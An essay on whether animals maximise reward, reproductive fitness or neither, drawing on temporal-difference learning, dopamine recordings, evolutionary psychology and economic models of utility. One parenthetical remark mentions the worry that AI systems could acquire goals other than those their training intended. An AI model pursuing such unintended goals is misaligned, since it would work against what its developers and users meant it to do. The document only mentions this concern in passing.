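The other half of the case is that animals need quick feedback to learn. A rat that finds a new food needs to know within minutes or hours whether to eat it again. A sweet taste arrives within a second of the bite, so she can learn from it. She couldn't learn from how many grandchildren each food brought her, because she would die before finding out. Even if she lived long enough, she couldn't tell which of her thousands of choices had made the difference.

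Even so, many useful actions pay off only after several further steps. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, deals with this by letting the learner update its predictions before the final outcome arrives. At each step it calculates a prediction error:

e = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value of the situation the learner was in, V(s′) is the value of the situation it has moved to, and γ is the discount on future reward. If things have turned out better than predicted, e is positive. The learner then corrects its old prediction by a fraction of the error:

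new V(s) = V(s) + αe

The fraction α is the learning rate. Suppose a monkey sees a light and then receives one unit of juice, after which nothing more happens, so V(s′) is zero when the juice arrives. Let α be 0.5, and ignore discounting by setting γ to 1. On the first trial the monkey predicts no reward, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. On the third trial the error is 0.25, and the value rises to 0.875.

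There is also an error when the light comes on. If the light appears at unpredictable moments, the monkey expects nothing just beforehand, so the error is 0 + V(light) − 0, which is the value the light has acquired so far.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Light's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

With practice, the error moves from the juice to the light. If no juice arrives on the fourth trial, the error at the moment it was due is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

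The monkey can now learn from the light about whatever comes before it. If a sound precedes the light, the first pairing produces an error of 0.875 when the light comes on, and the sound's value rises to about 0.44 before any juice has appeared. In this way value spreads back from a reward to the steps that lead to it. The same error can also train actions. When a left turn leads to something better than predicted, the learner becomes more likely to turn left there again.

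### Dopamine and the prediction error

The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz had recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys receiving drops of juice. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared such recordings with the error in temporal-difference learning. An unexpected drop of juice made the neurons fire in a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a signal preceded the juice, the neurons responded to the signal instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, they fired less than usual at about the time it was due.

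The equation predicts all three results, and computer scientists had written it down before anyone compared it with dopamine. Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals had rejected an earlier paper on the idea seven times before one published it in 1996.

In 2022, Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported that, as mice learned, their dopamine response gradually shifted from the time of the reward towards the time of the cue. Temporal-difference learning predicts this shift if the interval between cue and reward consists of many short steps. In the same year, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that a different rule better fitted dopamine release in mice. Under their rule, an animal learns by working backwards from a reward to what usually precedes it, instead of forwards from a cue to the reward. The disagreement is about how animals learn from rewards, and an animal could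 learn to obtain more reward by either rule.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, cite two further findings against a single signal. Lee and colleagues (2024) concluded that individual dopamine neurons carry prediction errors about different features of a situation. Weber and colleagues (2025) described several independent pathways that carry rewards from inside the body to the dopamine system. Neurons could carry different errors about a single kind of reward. One might handle what a light predicts and another what a sound predicts, with both contributing to the same total. Independent reward pathways are harder to reconcile with a single number, unless they converge before the animal chooses.

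In the theory, the prediction error corrects the animal's predictions, and the corrected predictions help the animal obtain reward. This does not mean that the monkey maximises the error itself. A well-trained monkey gets as much juice as before with almost no error when the juice arrives, and if it were maximising error, it should prefer to be surprised.

### The claim that reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind extended the reward view from learning to intelligence as a whole in *Reward is enough* (2021). They proposed that intelligence and its abilities, in animals and machines, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Their example is a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger. To keep hunger low all year, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals about them. A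 single goal would then explain why the squirrel has all these abilities, which we wouldn't learn by studying its memory or eyesight separately.

Silver and his co-authors also suggest that evolution maximising fitness may explain the brain a baby is born with, and that learning from an internal reward may explain how that brain becomes an adult's.

But *Reward is enough* also says that the squirrel might be maximising its survival time, its freedom from pain or its reproductive success, and would need much the same abilities in each case. If reproductive success can be the reward, the reward view no longer conflicts with the offspring view. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless".

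Silver and colleagues anticipated part of this complaint. They accept that a theorist can invent a reward to fit any behaviour, but say they are claiming something stronger, that simple rewards in a complex world will produce many abilities nobody specifically rewarded. Even if that is true of squirrels, we still need another way to find out what a squirrel's reward is. The dopamine recordings are more useful for deciding what animals maximise, because they offer a way to identify an animal's rewards independently of the choices those rewards are supposed to explain.

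### Whether one number is enough

Silver and his co-authors define reward as a scalar, a single number. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that animals have several drives, including hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, which do not always reduce to one number. An animal must respond to pain at once, for example, but can put off eating for hours or days.

Part of their objection is mathematical. Suppose the rat can visit only one of three places before dark. The first has 10 units of food and no water, the second has 10 units of water and no food, and the third has 4 units of each. If her reward is a weighted sum in which each unit of food counts for w and each unit of water for 1 − w, the three places are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever the weights, the better of the first two is worth at least 5, so she will never go to the third place, even if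 she needs some of both to survive the night.

The example shows that her reward can't be a weighted sum of the two amounts, but it could still be a single number. If it were the smaller of the two amounts, the places would score 0, 0 and 4, and she would go to the third. Vamplew and colleagues are also right that no single number can represent a strict priority, in which any amount of one good outweighs every amount of another. But this matters only if animals have such priorities, and Spurrett's argument suggests that these would often put them at a serious disadvantage.

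Hamidi and Deacon give a harder case, in which an animal gathers food while keeping its risk within a limit. Suppose staying in the burrow brings no food and no risk, a rich patch brings 10 units of food and a 2% chance of meeting a predator, and the animal's average risk must not exceed 1%. Its best policy is to go out on half of all days, chosen at random, for an average of 5 units of food a day. Now suppose it instead maximises a single reward, equal to food minus a penalty of k for each percentage point of risk. The patch is worth 10 − 2k and the burrow 0, so the animal should always go out if k is below 5 and never go out if k is above 5. If k is exactly 5, going out half the time is no better than any other policy. Other rewards have the same problem, because a random mixture of two options never scores higher than the better option.

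The animal in this example violates independence, a condition that preferences must satisfy for a single reward to represent them. Independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to still prefer A when both are mixed with the same third option. The animal prefers the burrow to the patch, because going out every day breaks its limit. But when each is mixed half-and-half with days in the burrow, it prefers the mixture containing the patch.

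The proof is sound, but it is unclear whether any animal has such a goal. Hamidi and Deacon argue that bodily needs work as limits, because an animal dies if its temperature or water level strays too far. But a reward could include a steep penalty near the lethal level. An animal that goes out on half of all days may be hungrier on those days, and a reward that depends on hunger would then explain its behaviour. Hungry animals also accept more danger than well-fed ones, as we would expect if they weighed danger against food instead of keeping it below a fixed limit.

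*Reward Is Not Enough*, a forum post, describes a problem with using a single reward signal for both learning and decisions. A young songbird has to practise its song, so a designer might give it more reward the better it sings. But the bird also uses reward to decide how to divide its time between singing and looking for food. A beginner would get little reward from practising and would leave to feed, while an expert would keep singing after it had nothing left to learn. One solution is to send one signal to the circuits that learn the song and another to those that decide what to do next. It would then be incomplete to say that the bird maximises reward without specifying which signal.

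### Rewards that depend on the body's needs

The same event can be rewarding at one time and unpleasant at another. Cabanac reports that people enjoy moderate heat on the skin when they are too cold and dislike it when they are too hot. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built this into reinforcement learning in 2014 by tying reward to the body's set points, the levels of water, temperature and other quantities it needs to maintain. In their model, an event is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set points.

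In a simplified version of their theory, an animal's drive is the sum of its squared distances from its set points, and its reward is the amount by which that drive falls. A rat that is 3 units short of water and 2 units short of warmth has a drive of 9 + 4 = 13. One unit of water would reduce it to 8, for a reward of 5, while one unit of warmth would reduce it to 10, for a reward of 3, so she should drink first. A second unit of water would bring a reward of 3 and a third only 1, so after two units she should get warm instead. A fourth unit of water would take her past the set point, for a reward of −1.

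This partly answers the objection about multiple drives, because thirst and cold contribute to a single number. It also changes what it means to maximise reward. Without discounting, the rewards on any path add up to the total fall in drive, so this rat can never gain more than 13, however much she drinks. She can't gain reward by making herself thirsty to enjoy a drink, because she loses as much in becoming thirsty as she gains by drinking. With discounting she would do worse, because the loss comes first.

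She therefore maximises her reward by returning to her set points and staying there. If reward is calculated this way, "she maximises reward" and "she keeps her body in balance" describe the same behaviour, although Hamidi and Deacon describe theories of bodily balance as long-standing rivals to the reward view. The scheme is less convincing for mates or pups, which have no obvious set point in the body.

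### Which quantity the animal maximises

Cabanac held that the common scale is pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has since argued that the brain handles "wanting" a reward (being motivated to get it) separately from "liking" it. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine stop seeking food and starve unless fed, but they still lick their lips at a sweet taste as other rats do. Mutant mice with unusually high dopamine pursue a sweet food more eagerly than normal mice but show no more signs of enjoying it.

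Spurrett reports that most brain scientists in the field now accept that wanting and liking are separate, and that only wanting looks likely to let us interpret behaviour as consistent with a scale of value. He also cites mountaineers, who seem strongly motivated to do something that involves a good deal of pain. If wanting and liking can differ, the claim that animals maximise reward could mean that they do what they most want or that they get what they most like, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

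A defender of the reward view could reply that in reinforcement learning neither wanting nor liking is the reward. Wanting may be closer to value, the prediction of reward that drives the choice. On this reading, an animal that wants something more than it likes it is predicting too much reward, and it is failing to maximise reward. A weaker reply is that reward is whatever the animal wants. Then "the animal does what it most wants" may be true of any animal that does anything, unless someone can measure wanting before the choice, as Platt and Glimcher tried to do in monkeys.

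Animals also discount delayed rewards in a way the standard equation doesn't allow. Many seem to value a reward roughly in inverse proportion to its delay. Suppose a pigeon values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in minutes. Offered 4 grains now or 9 grains in two minutes, it compares 4 with 9/3 = 3 and takes the smaller reward. If both rewards are three minutes further off, it compares 4/4 = 1 with 9/6 = 1.5 and prefers the larger. As the time approaches, it will switch to the smaller reward, although it has learned nothing new. This could not happen with a constant γ, because three more minutes would shrink both values by the same proportion.

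So this pigeon does not maximise any single discounted sum from start to finish. Spurrett suggests that brains may compress information about delays, much as the eye registers brightness relative to its surroundings, and that the reversals are a side effect. The pigeon would then roughly maximise reward, but with a distorted sense of time. That defence seems reasonable, provided the distortion is regular enough to be used to predict the pigeon's choices.

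### Which animals the case covers

An animal that learns from rewards must have an expectation to compare them with, so Spurrett treats such learning as a sign that the animal represents value. By that test, the case extends well beyond mammals and birds. Researchers have found reward learning in bees, flies, cockroaches and ants, in crabs, crayfish and lobsters, and in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. Spurrett leaves out nematode worms, which apparently cannot learn this way, although dopamine affects how they move.

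The case does not cover plants or bacteria. Some experimenters have found that a plant's growth can respond to a neutral cue that used to predict light, and call this learning, but Spurrett's argument concerns animals that choose between actions such as feeding, fighting and nesting. A bacterium keeps its acidity and other internal conditions within limits and swims towards useful chemicals, but it has no brain to compare these activities. The offspring view still applies to both.

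The reward view also doesn't cover everything that an animal with a brain does. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn that lions are dangerous. A human infant's first movements to get milk may be reflexes that it never weighs against an alternative. Spurrett's other example is the number of eggs in a bird's clutch, which an experimenter probably could not change by rewarding the bird for laying more. A great tit may learn from reward where to look for caterpillars without learning from reward how many eggs to lay.

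## The case that organisms maximise neither

On the third view, a great tit's search for caterpillars and the size of its clutch are produced by separate mechanisms, which operate whether or not they still lead to offspring. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers" (quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*).

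### From past selection to present behaviour

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that the fact that a behaviour helps an animal breed today does not explain why the animal behaves that way. An animal receives its genes at conception, and they are genes that did well in earlier generations. What happens to the animal afterwards can affect which genes later generations carry, but it can't affect the design the animal already has.

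Nor can selection adjust an animal's behaviour to the situation it is in now. Selection can only leave it with mechanisms that respond to certain cues, and their responses will suit the present only where the present resembles the past. One of Tooby and Cosmides's illustrations is a kangaroo rat that runs a greater risk from shrikes, which are predatory birds, when the moon is full. Suppose that feeding outside on a moonlit night gains the rat 1 unit of fitness where there are no shrikes and costs it 3 where there are. If its ancestors spent half their time in each kind of place and could not tell which they were in, going out brought them an average of

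(1 − 3) / 2 = −1

Selection would therefore favour rats that stay in their burrows on moonlit nights. A rat now in a valley that the shrikes have left would still stay in, and would lose 1 unit of fitness each time.

Tooby and Cosmides call the conditions that shaped a mechanism its environment of evolutionary adaptedness. They mean a statistical summary of past conditions, weighted by how common each was and how much it affected fitness, rather than a place such as the African savannah. The anthropologist Paul Turke had complained that evolutionary psychologists treat the past as uniform, and that nobody can observe it. Tooby and Cosmides reply that a statistical summary can describe variable conditions, and that the difficulty of studying the past doesn't justify substituting the present. That seems right, but where nobody has independent evidence about past conditions, a theorist can choose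 whichever conditions fit the behaviour.

Tooby and Cosmides take their main human example from Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from an early age. These children later showed little sexual interest in one another. They attribute this to a mechanism that treats close contact in the first years of life as a sign of kinship and reduces sexual interest. Among our ancestors, children who grew up so closely were often siblings, and any offspring they had together would have had a higher risk of inherited disease. In a kibbutz, the same mechanism reduced interest in suitable partners.

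If Tooby and Cosmides are right about this mechanism, the example is strong evidence that people don't choose partners by estimating their future offspring. Members of a kibbutz knew that most of their companions were not their siblings, and anyone estimating which partner would give them the most healthy children could have used that knowledge.

A researcher who assumes that behaviour maximises fitness would look for a hidden advantage in avoiding childhood companions. Tooby and Cosmides invent one to show how easy this is, suggesting that strangers may be easier to deceive than people who have known you since infancy. They object that researchers can always add such considerations until the behaviour appears to increase fitness.

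### Why a brain needs more than the goal of offspring

Even so, a brain might in principle contain a general instruction to have offspring and work out how to follow it. In 1988 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested that a single rule, such as maximising the number of offspring reared to maturity, could produce a wide variety of social systems in different conditions. Symons replies that a brain with such a rule would be like a chess program whose only rule is "win". White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 possible replies. None of the 400 resulting sequences wins the game, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one opening move to another.

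*The Evolution of Moral Cognition* similarly argues that a general-purpose human mind, without programs specialised for different areas of social life, could not compute which available action would lead to the most offspring in the distant future.

The chess comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Symons wants. A working chess program tests for checkmate, as well as generating moves and scoring positions. Similarly, a brain would need much more than the goal of having offspring, but it could still have that goal. A person can decide to have as many children as possible and plan accordingly, though this doesn't show whether selection would build such a goal into a brain.

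The argument is more convincing as a reason to expect specialised mechanisms. Symons describes Margie Profet's hypothesis that pregnancy sickness protects the embryo while its organs are forming. Bitter and pungent tastes often indicate toxins, and they become more likely to cause nausea in the first three months of pregnancy. A woman could hardly discover the benefit herself, because she has only a few pregnancies and usually can't tell why one failed. But if women with these aversions lost fewer embryos over many generations, selection could have spread the aversions without anyone understanding their purpose. Symons notes that it is uncertain whether pregnancy sickness occurs in every culture.

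Adaptation-executers can still have goals. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some psychological mechanisms contain feedback systems, which adjust behaviour until the animal reaches a state that it represents internally. A mother rat's search for a missing pup could be an example. But they reject the inference that, because evolution favours fitness, fitness must be the animal's own goal. They compare talk of animals pursuing fitness to a physicist's remark that a particle "wants" to decay, which is harmless if nobody takes it literally.

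### What counting children can test

The dispute also affects how researchers should test claims about human evolution. In the 1980s, several anthropologists compared how many children people had depending on how they behaved. Turke defended this method as a way to learn about the mechanisms of the mind, using Napoleon Chagnon's research on the Yanomamo, an Amazonian people, as one example. Chagnon found that men who had killed had more children, on average, than other men of about the same age. Turke thought a link between a reputation for fierceness and number of children would support the hypothesis that Yanomamo men have an adaptation for seeking such a reputation.

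Symons points out that Chagnon measured killing rather than reputation, and did not claim to be testing a hypothesis about an adaptation. Chagnon assumed that people imitate successful behaviour and pursue what their culture values. Symons says that Chagnon would hardly have rejected these assumptions if the killers had turned out to have fewer children.

Symons also objects that these comparisons leave out the dead. For example, four of ten violent men might die childless before the anthropologist arrives, while the other six have 5 children each. If ten peaceful men all survive and have 4 children each, the violent men appear to do better among the living, by 5 children to 4. But all ten violent men have only 30 children between them, an average of 3.

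A comparison can also miss an effect that is very important for selection. Suppose people with an inherited trait average 2.02 children and everyone else averages 2. If the number of children typically varies by about 1.5 either side of the average, a researcher would need roughly 90,000 people of each type to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Yet if the trait bred true and kept this 1% advantage, it would spread from 1% of the population to half of it in about 460 generations.

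In other cases the comparison is reliable but uninformative. People who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but this doesn't explain how they see the truck or move their legs. A study of Tibetan families concluded that marrying several brothers to one wife increased fitness in certain conditions. Those conditions included landlords, monasteries and taxes, which Symons says had not existed for long enough to shape a psychological mechanism.

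These objections do less damage to the experiment with great tit chicks in Wytham Wood. Symons accepts that measuring reproduction can be useful when it reveals something about an animal's design, and this experiment showed how well clutch size matched the parents' abilities, though not how a bird comes to lay that number of eggs.

Turke makes a more interesting argument about consciousness, proposing that people evolved the ability to imagine social scenarios because culture kept presenting them with new conditions. If so, they might pursue fitness successfully even in a world their ancestors never knew. Tooby and Cosmides answer that planning also depends on the past, because a planner must first recognise a new situation as a case of something familiar, such as a threat. This shows that human planning has an evolutionary history, but not how well people can plan in new conditions. Symons's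 better evidence is that most people in industrial societies knowingly have far fewer children than they could.

Defenders of the offspring view need not claim that people consciously want descendants. The biologist Richard Alexander (1990) wrote that people may instead seek something like status, which may lead in turn to power, wealth and the resources needed for reproduction, and that they might even vehemently deny that reproductive success is their goal. So the two sides can agree about what people consciously want and still disagree about whether those wants still serve fitness when circumstances change.

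### Taste buds and thought experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, popularised the third view with an essay about taste, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Our ancestors often lacked sugar and fat, so a strong liking for them helped people survive. Many people now have too much of both, yet they still like the taste. Yudkowsky argues that taste buds keep working the same way when their effect on fitness changes, just as a screwdriver keeps its shape when it meets a screw it wasn't designed for.

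He adds that nobody deliberately maximising inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. That is an exaggeration, since one cookie is unlikely to affect anyone's number of descendants. His point is stronger when applied to a long-term diet. The LessWrong Wiki notes that if taste buds were trying to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

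Some likings do change with the body's needs, as Cabanac reported for warmth on the skin. The third view can accommodate both cases. Our ancestors were often too hot or too cold, so they needed a mechanism to respond to either. But if they rarely had too many calories and too few micronutrients at once, there was little selection for craving lettuce in that condition. The third view therefore predicts that our likings will adjust well to the shortages and excesses our ancestors regularly met, and poorly to new ones.

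Other arguments are based on whether we would accept an offer of more fitness. Suppose a surgeon could replace your enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with a calculator that did everything this enjoyment had done for your ancestors' fitness, such as leading them to safe places with plenty of food, and did it better. The surgeon would also make up for any loss of attractiveness to potential partners. Someone who cared only about fitness should agree, but most people would probably refuse.

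In a second, more extreme offer, you would die immediately and a machine made from your atoms would spread your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would see this as a wonderful opportunity, but most people would find it horrifying.

If people would refuse the first offer, they value the enjoyment of art for more than its contribution to fitness. They might still value children very highly, and a devoted parent might accept if the operation guaranteed ten more healthy children. The second offer shows that people do not value spreading their genes above everything else. We learn less from it about what they value instead, because someone could refuse out of fear of death, love of their existing children or doubt that the machine would work.

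Both arguments also assume that people can tell what they would do and why. A defender of the offspring view could reply that we should expect people to refuse, because anyone who openly preferred spreading their genes to art or to staying alive would make an alarming friend or partner. People might even deceive themselves about their motives in order to deceive others more convincingly. This reply weakens the thought experiments as evidence about hidden motives. But it also concedes that fitness is not the goal people find when they examine their own wishes, so the defender needs some other evidence that it is a goal of theirs at all. (Yudkowsky and others who use these arguments also draw a lesson about AI systems, which they fear could acquire goals other than the ones their training was meant to produce.)

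### The reply that executing adaptations is how animals maximise

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that he had confused how an animal behaves with why. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only executed instructions. We can still say it chose the moves it expected to be best, because executing instructions was how it chose them. The reader argued that animals likewise maximise their expected fitness by executing adaptations.

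On this account, animals can be maximisers even though they sometimes reduce their fitness, just as Deep Blue could lose a game because it had evaluated a position wrongly. Every maximiser must use an internal representation of what it maximises, and that representation may be wrong. An animal might use happiness to represent expected fitness, and a drug could then raise its happiness without raising its fitness. Even a plant could be said to "expect" conditions like those its ancestors experienced.

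Other readers replied that this account would fit any behaviour. If someone decides never to have children, the theorist can say that their genes "expected" different conditions. The reader who had made the objection answered that evolutionary explanations have never covered every case, since injury, disease and misconceptions can all prevent an animal from reproducing. He also suggested that contraception might sometimes increase fitness by allowing parents to invest more in fewer children. That suggestion can be tested by counting grandchildren, but if there are fewer of them, the theorist can still say that the genes "expected" different conditions.

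Whether the theory is testable depends on what "expected" means. Ordinarily, the expected fitness of an action a is

E[w(a)] = Σ P(s) × w(a, s)

Here P(s) is the probability of situation s, w(a, s) is the fitness that action a would bring in that situation, and Σ adds up the results over all situations. For the kangaroo rat on a moonlit night, let p be the probability that shrikes are about. Going out is worth (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p and staying in is worth 0, so the rat should stay in if p is above 1/4.

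If p describes the valley today, where there are no shrikes, the theory wrongly predicts that the rat will go out. If p describes the ancestral environment, it is 1/2, and the theory correctly predicts that the rat will stay in. We can test this version too, provided someone estimates p from evidence other than the rat's behaviour. But if p is whatever the rat "expects", and our only evidence of that is what the rat does, the theory is consistent with any result, because we would conclude that the rat expected shrikes if it stayed in and didn't if it went out.

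The second version makes the same prediction as the third view, which also says that animals behave in ways that helped their ancestors leave descendants. The predictions could still differ for an animal that learns that its circumstances have changed. A chess player normally protects the queen, but only as a means to winning, and will sacrifice it on seeing that this leads to checkmate. If descendants were an animal's goal in the way that winning is the player's, we would expect the animal to abandon a substitute goal on learning that it no longer led to descendants.

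People often fail this test. Someone who knows that a sweetener contains no calories can still enjoy the taste, and knowing that they were unrelated did not make kibbutz members attracted to the companions they grew up with. People do sometimes resist sweet food for their health or appearance, but these are further goals of the same kind as sweetness, so this is not evidence that people are pursuing descendants.

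The comparison with Deep Blue is weakest here. Deep Blue relied on approximate scores for most positions, but it could also recognise checkmate, so its program represented winning. The reader's objection includes no evidence that anything in an animal represents having descendants in the same way. Selection does explain why animals have the mechanisms they do, and biologists can often predict behaviour by asking what used to increase fitness, but both can be true even if animals aren't pursuing fitness now.

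### Whether a reward system is one of the adaptations

The third view clearly conflicts with the claim that animals pursue offspring, but it may not conflict with the reward view, because a reward system could itself be an adaptation. Yudkowsky describes a taste bud as a sensor connected to "reinforcement circuitry", which makes a person want more food like what they have just eaten. If that is right, a person who learns to prefer chocolate is executing an adaptation that works by reward.

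Symons gives an example that suits both views. The Efe are hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. The anthropologist Robert Bailey reported that about half of the men and a third of the women smoked, although tobacco and cannabis had reached them only recently. He knew Efe who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for a twelve-hour supply. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and wealthier men were more likely to get wives.

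A researcher who expects behaviour to maximise fitness has to look for a hidden benefit in smoking drugs such as cannabis. Symons sees no reason to expect one, and suggests using the drugs to learn about the brain mechanisms they affect. A supporter of the reward view could add that smoking them is a form of wireheading. Both Symons and the supporter could be right, since a reward system that evolved in a world without cannabis may respond to it anyway.

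Many of the specialised mechanisms that Tooby and Cosmides have in mind could also work by changing what an animal finds rewarding. Growing up with someone could reduce the reward of sex with them later, and pregnancy could make bitter food more unpleasant. A person with these mechanisms might still maximise reward, but their reward function would be complicated and depend on their childhood and the state of their body. Other adaptations, such as fever, need not involve reward.

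The two views conflict if the reward view is that all of an animal's choices depend on one common scale. Tooby and Cosmides describe emotions as adaptations that switch an animal into a mode suited to a recurring kind of situation. Fear might put a rat into a mode in which it ignores food, or it might only increase the weight the rat gives to danger. An experimenter could try to tell which by offering a frightened rat more and more food to come out of hiding. If the rat eventually comes out, it is probably weighing the food against the danger. If no amount of food brings it out, fear has probably overridden the comparison, and reward would not explain that choice even if it explained most others.

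## Why selection would give animals rewards instead of the goal of offspring

A rat that weighs food against danger needs an inherited rule for how much each counts. On the last of the four views, selection shaped that rule through its effect on offspring. Rats inherit slight differences in what they find rewarding, and each rat tries to get as much reward as it can. When those differences lead some rats to raise more young, more of the next generation inherits what those rats found rewarding.

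If selection favours whichever reward function leads to the most offspring, it isn't obvious why animals would end up with rewards for food, warmth and sex instead of a reward for offspring alone. An animal with only that reward would want food only when it helped the animal have offspring. Economists have given the most exact answers to this puzzle. In their models, the animal tries to maximise utility, which plays the role that a neuroscientist would give to reward.

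### Why wanting only offspring requires accurate beliefs

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) starts with an animal that makes a single decision. It can eat something or leave it, and it succeeds if it then survives long enough to reproduce. Its chance of success is p if it eats and q if it doesn't. Both chances vary from one occasion to the next, since a rival may be guarding the food or a drought may be coming. The animal has to estimate each chance from imperfect signs.

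It gets a utility of 1 from success and 0 from failure. It also gets a utility of y from the act of eating, whatever happens afterwards. If y is zero, it cares about nothing except success. Let d be its estimate of p minus its estimate of q, which is how much it thinks eating would improve its chances. Eating has an expected utility of y plus the estimate of p, while not eating has an expected utility equal to the estimate of q. The animal therefore eats if

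y + d > 0

or, equivalently, if d is greater than −y. A positive y makes it eat on some occasions when it believes that eating will reduce its chances.

Selection favours whichever y produces the most successes. To find it, consider the occasions when the animal is exactly undecided, so that d = −y. If eating on these occasions would raise the true chance of success on average, an animal with a slightly higher y would do better, because it would eat. If eating would lower the true chance, an animal with a slightly lower y would do better. The best y therefore satisfies

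E[p − q | d = −y] = 0

The left-hand side is the average true gain from eating when the animal estimates that gain at −y. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that this average never falls as the estimate rises, so no other value of y does better.

If the animal's estimates are accurate, the true gain is zero when the estimated gain is zero, so the best y is zero. An animal that understood the world perfectly should therefore care only about success. For any other animal, y = 0 is best only if its errors happen to cancel out on the occasions when it thinks eating makes no difference.

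Suppose that for a particular animal the true gain averages

0.06 + 0.6d

This is zero when d = −0.1, so the best y is 0.1.

| Estimated gain, d | Average true gain | Eats if y = 0? | Eats if y = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | −0.03 | no | no |
| −0.05 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | yes | yes |
| 0.35 | 0.27 | yes | yes |

The liking for food makes a difference in the second row. There the animal thinks eating would lower its chance of success by five percentage points, when eating would actually raise that chance by three.

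Selection still favours this liking even if the animal overrates food on average. If its estimates average 0.2, for example, the true gain averages 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.18, slightly less than the animal thinks. Its overestimates occur when the food is clearly worth having, so they don't change what it does, and only its mistakes near the point of indecision matter.

The strength of a reward is therefore a poor guide to how much an action contributes to fitness. An action needs no reward of its own if the animal already understands and wants its result. An animal that likes sex, and knows that courtship leads to sex, doesn't also have to like courtship. Rewards should be strongest where the animal's own estimates carry little information. If the true gain in the example were 0.06 + 0.2d, the best y would rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Samuelson and Swinkels think this principle may explain why people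 can't go more than a few seconds without blinking, since nobody is likely to have reliable evidence that blinking is a bad idea.

### Why selection does not correct the beliefs instead

Selection could in principle leave an animal's goal alone and improve its beliefs, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that likings are much easier to change. Some people happen to like carrots a little more than others do, and those whose liking benefits them most will leave more descendants, however complicated the chemistry. Getting the same result through beliefs would require built-in knowledge of vitamin A, its effects on the body and how the body's condition affects reproduction.

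Their proof relies on a stricter version of this idea, in which the animal must use the same rule to turn every sign into an estimate, whatever the sign is about. In one of their examples, p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal observes it exactly. q is always 1/3, but the animal's only sign of it is a random number between 0 and 1. If the animal cares only about success, it eats whenever the first sign is higher than the second, and it succeeds half the time. Changing the rule can't help, because any rule that turns higher signs into higher estimates leads to the same choices. But if the animal takes both signs at face value and also has a liking for eating, its success rate rises to about 52.5% at the best y, which is 1/3. With perfect information it would succeed about 55.6% of the time.

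The argument would fail if the animal could use separate rules for signs about eating and signs about going without, because it could then learn or inherit a habit of ignoring the useless sign. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic. They claim only that an animal's ways of forming beliefs must be crude compared with the variety of situations it meets. That seems likely, but the model assumes it, and whether it is true depends on which changes mutations can easily make to a brain.

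### When the liking no longer helps

Suppose the descendants of the animal with y = 0.1 live where food is plentiful, and the true gain from eating there is d − 0.05. They inherited the same liking, so they still eat whenever d is above −0.1. When d is just above −0.1, eating lowers their chance of success by almost 15 percentage points. An animal with no liking for food would never accept a loss of more than 5 points. The best y is now −0.05, a slight distaste, but selection would need many generations to produce it.

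Better information would only partly protect them. If one of these animals learned exactly how each meal would affect its chance of success, so that d always equalled the true gain, it would still eat whenever the loss was smaller than 10 points. This is because the liking is part of what it wants and doesn't depend on any belief. The taste for calorie-free sweeteners may persist for the same reason.

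The joined view explains mismatch as a change in the relation between an animal's utility and its chance of leaving offspring. The animal still competently maximises the same utility as its ancestors did.

### Temptation and fear

Samuelson and Swinkels also offer an explanation for rewards that look irrational even in the environment that produced them. Suppose a hunter can judge fairly well whether a hunting trip is too dangerous, but can't judge whether it is safe to skip a meal, because famine may follow many good years. A fixed liking for steak can't suit both decisions, because if it is strong enough to make him eat the steak in front of him, it will also make him go on trips that are too dangerous.

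A penalty for leaving a visible steak uneaten would solve the problem. In one of their numerical examples, the best liking for the option is 1/8 and the best penalty for turning it down when it is in plain view is 1/4. With these values, the hunter's push towards steak would be 1/8 while he still had to catch the animal, and 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8 once the meat was in front of him. He would then follow his own judgement more closely when deciding whether to hunt than when deciding whether to eat, as he should.

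A person with this utility function would prefer a restaurant that didn't serve steak, even if he were certain to order salad at either one. Samuelson and Swinkels see the same motive in people who put away the cashews before dinner. If they are right, the reward from an action depends partly on what the animal can see it is giving up. An experimenter who measured the reward from salad with no steak nearby would then wrongly predict the reward from salad in a steakhouse.

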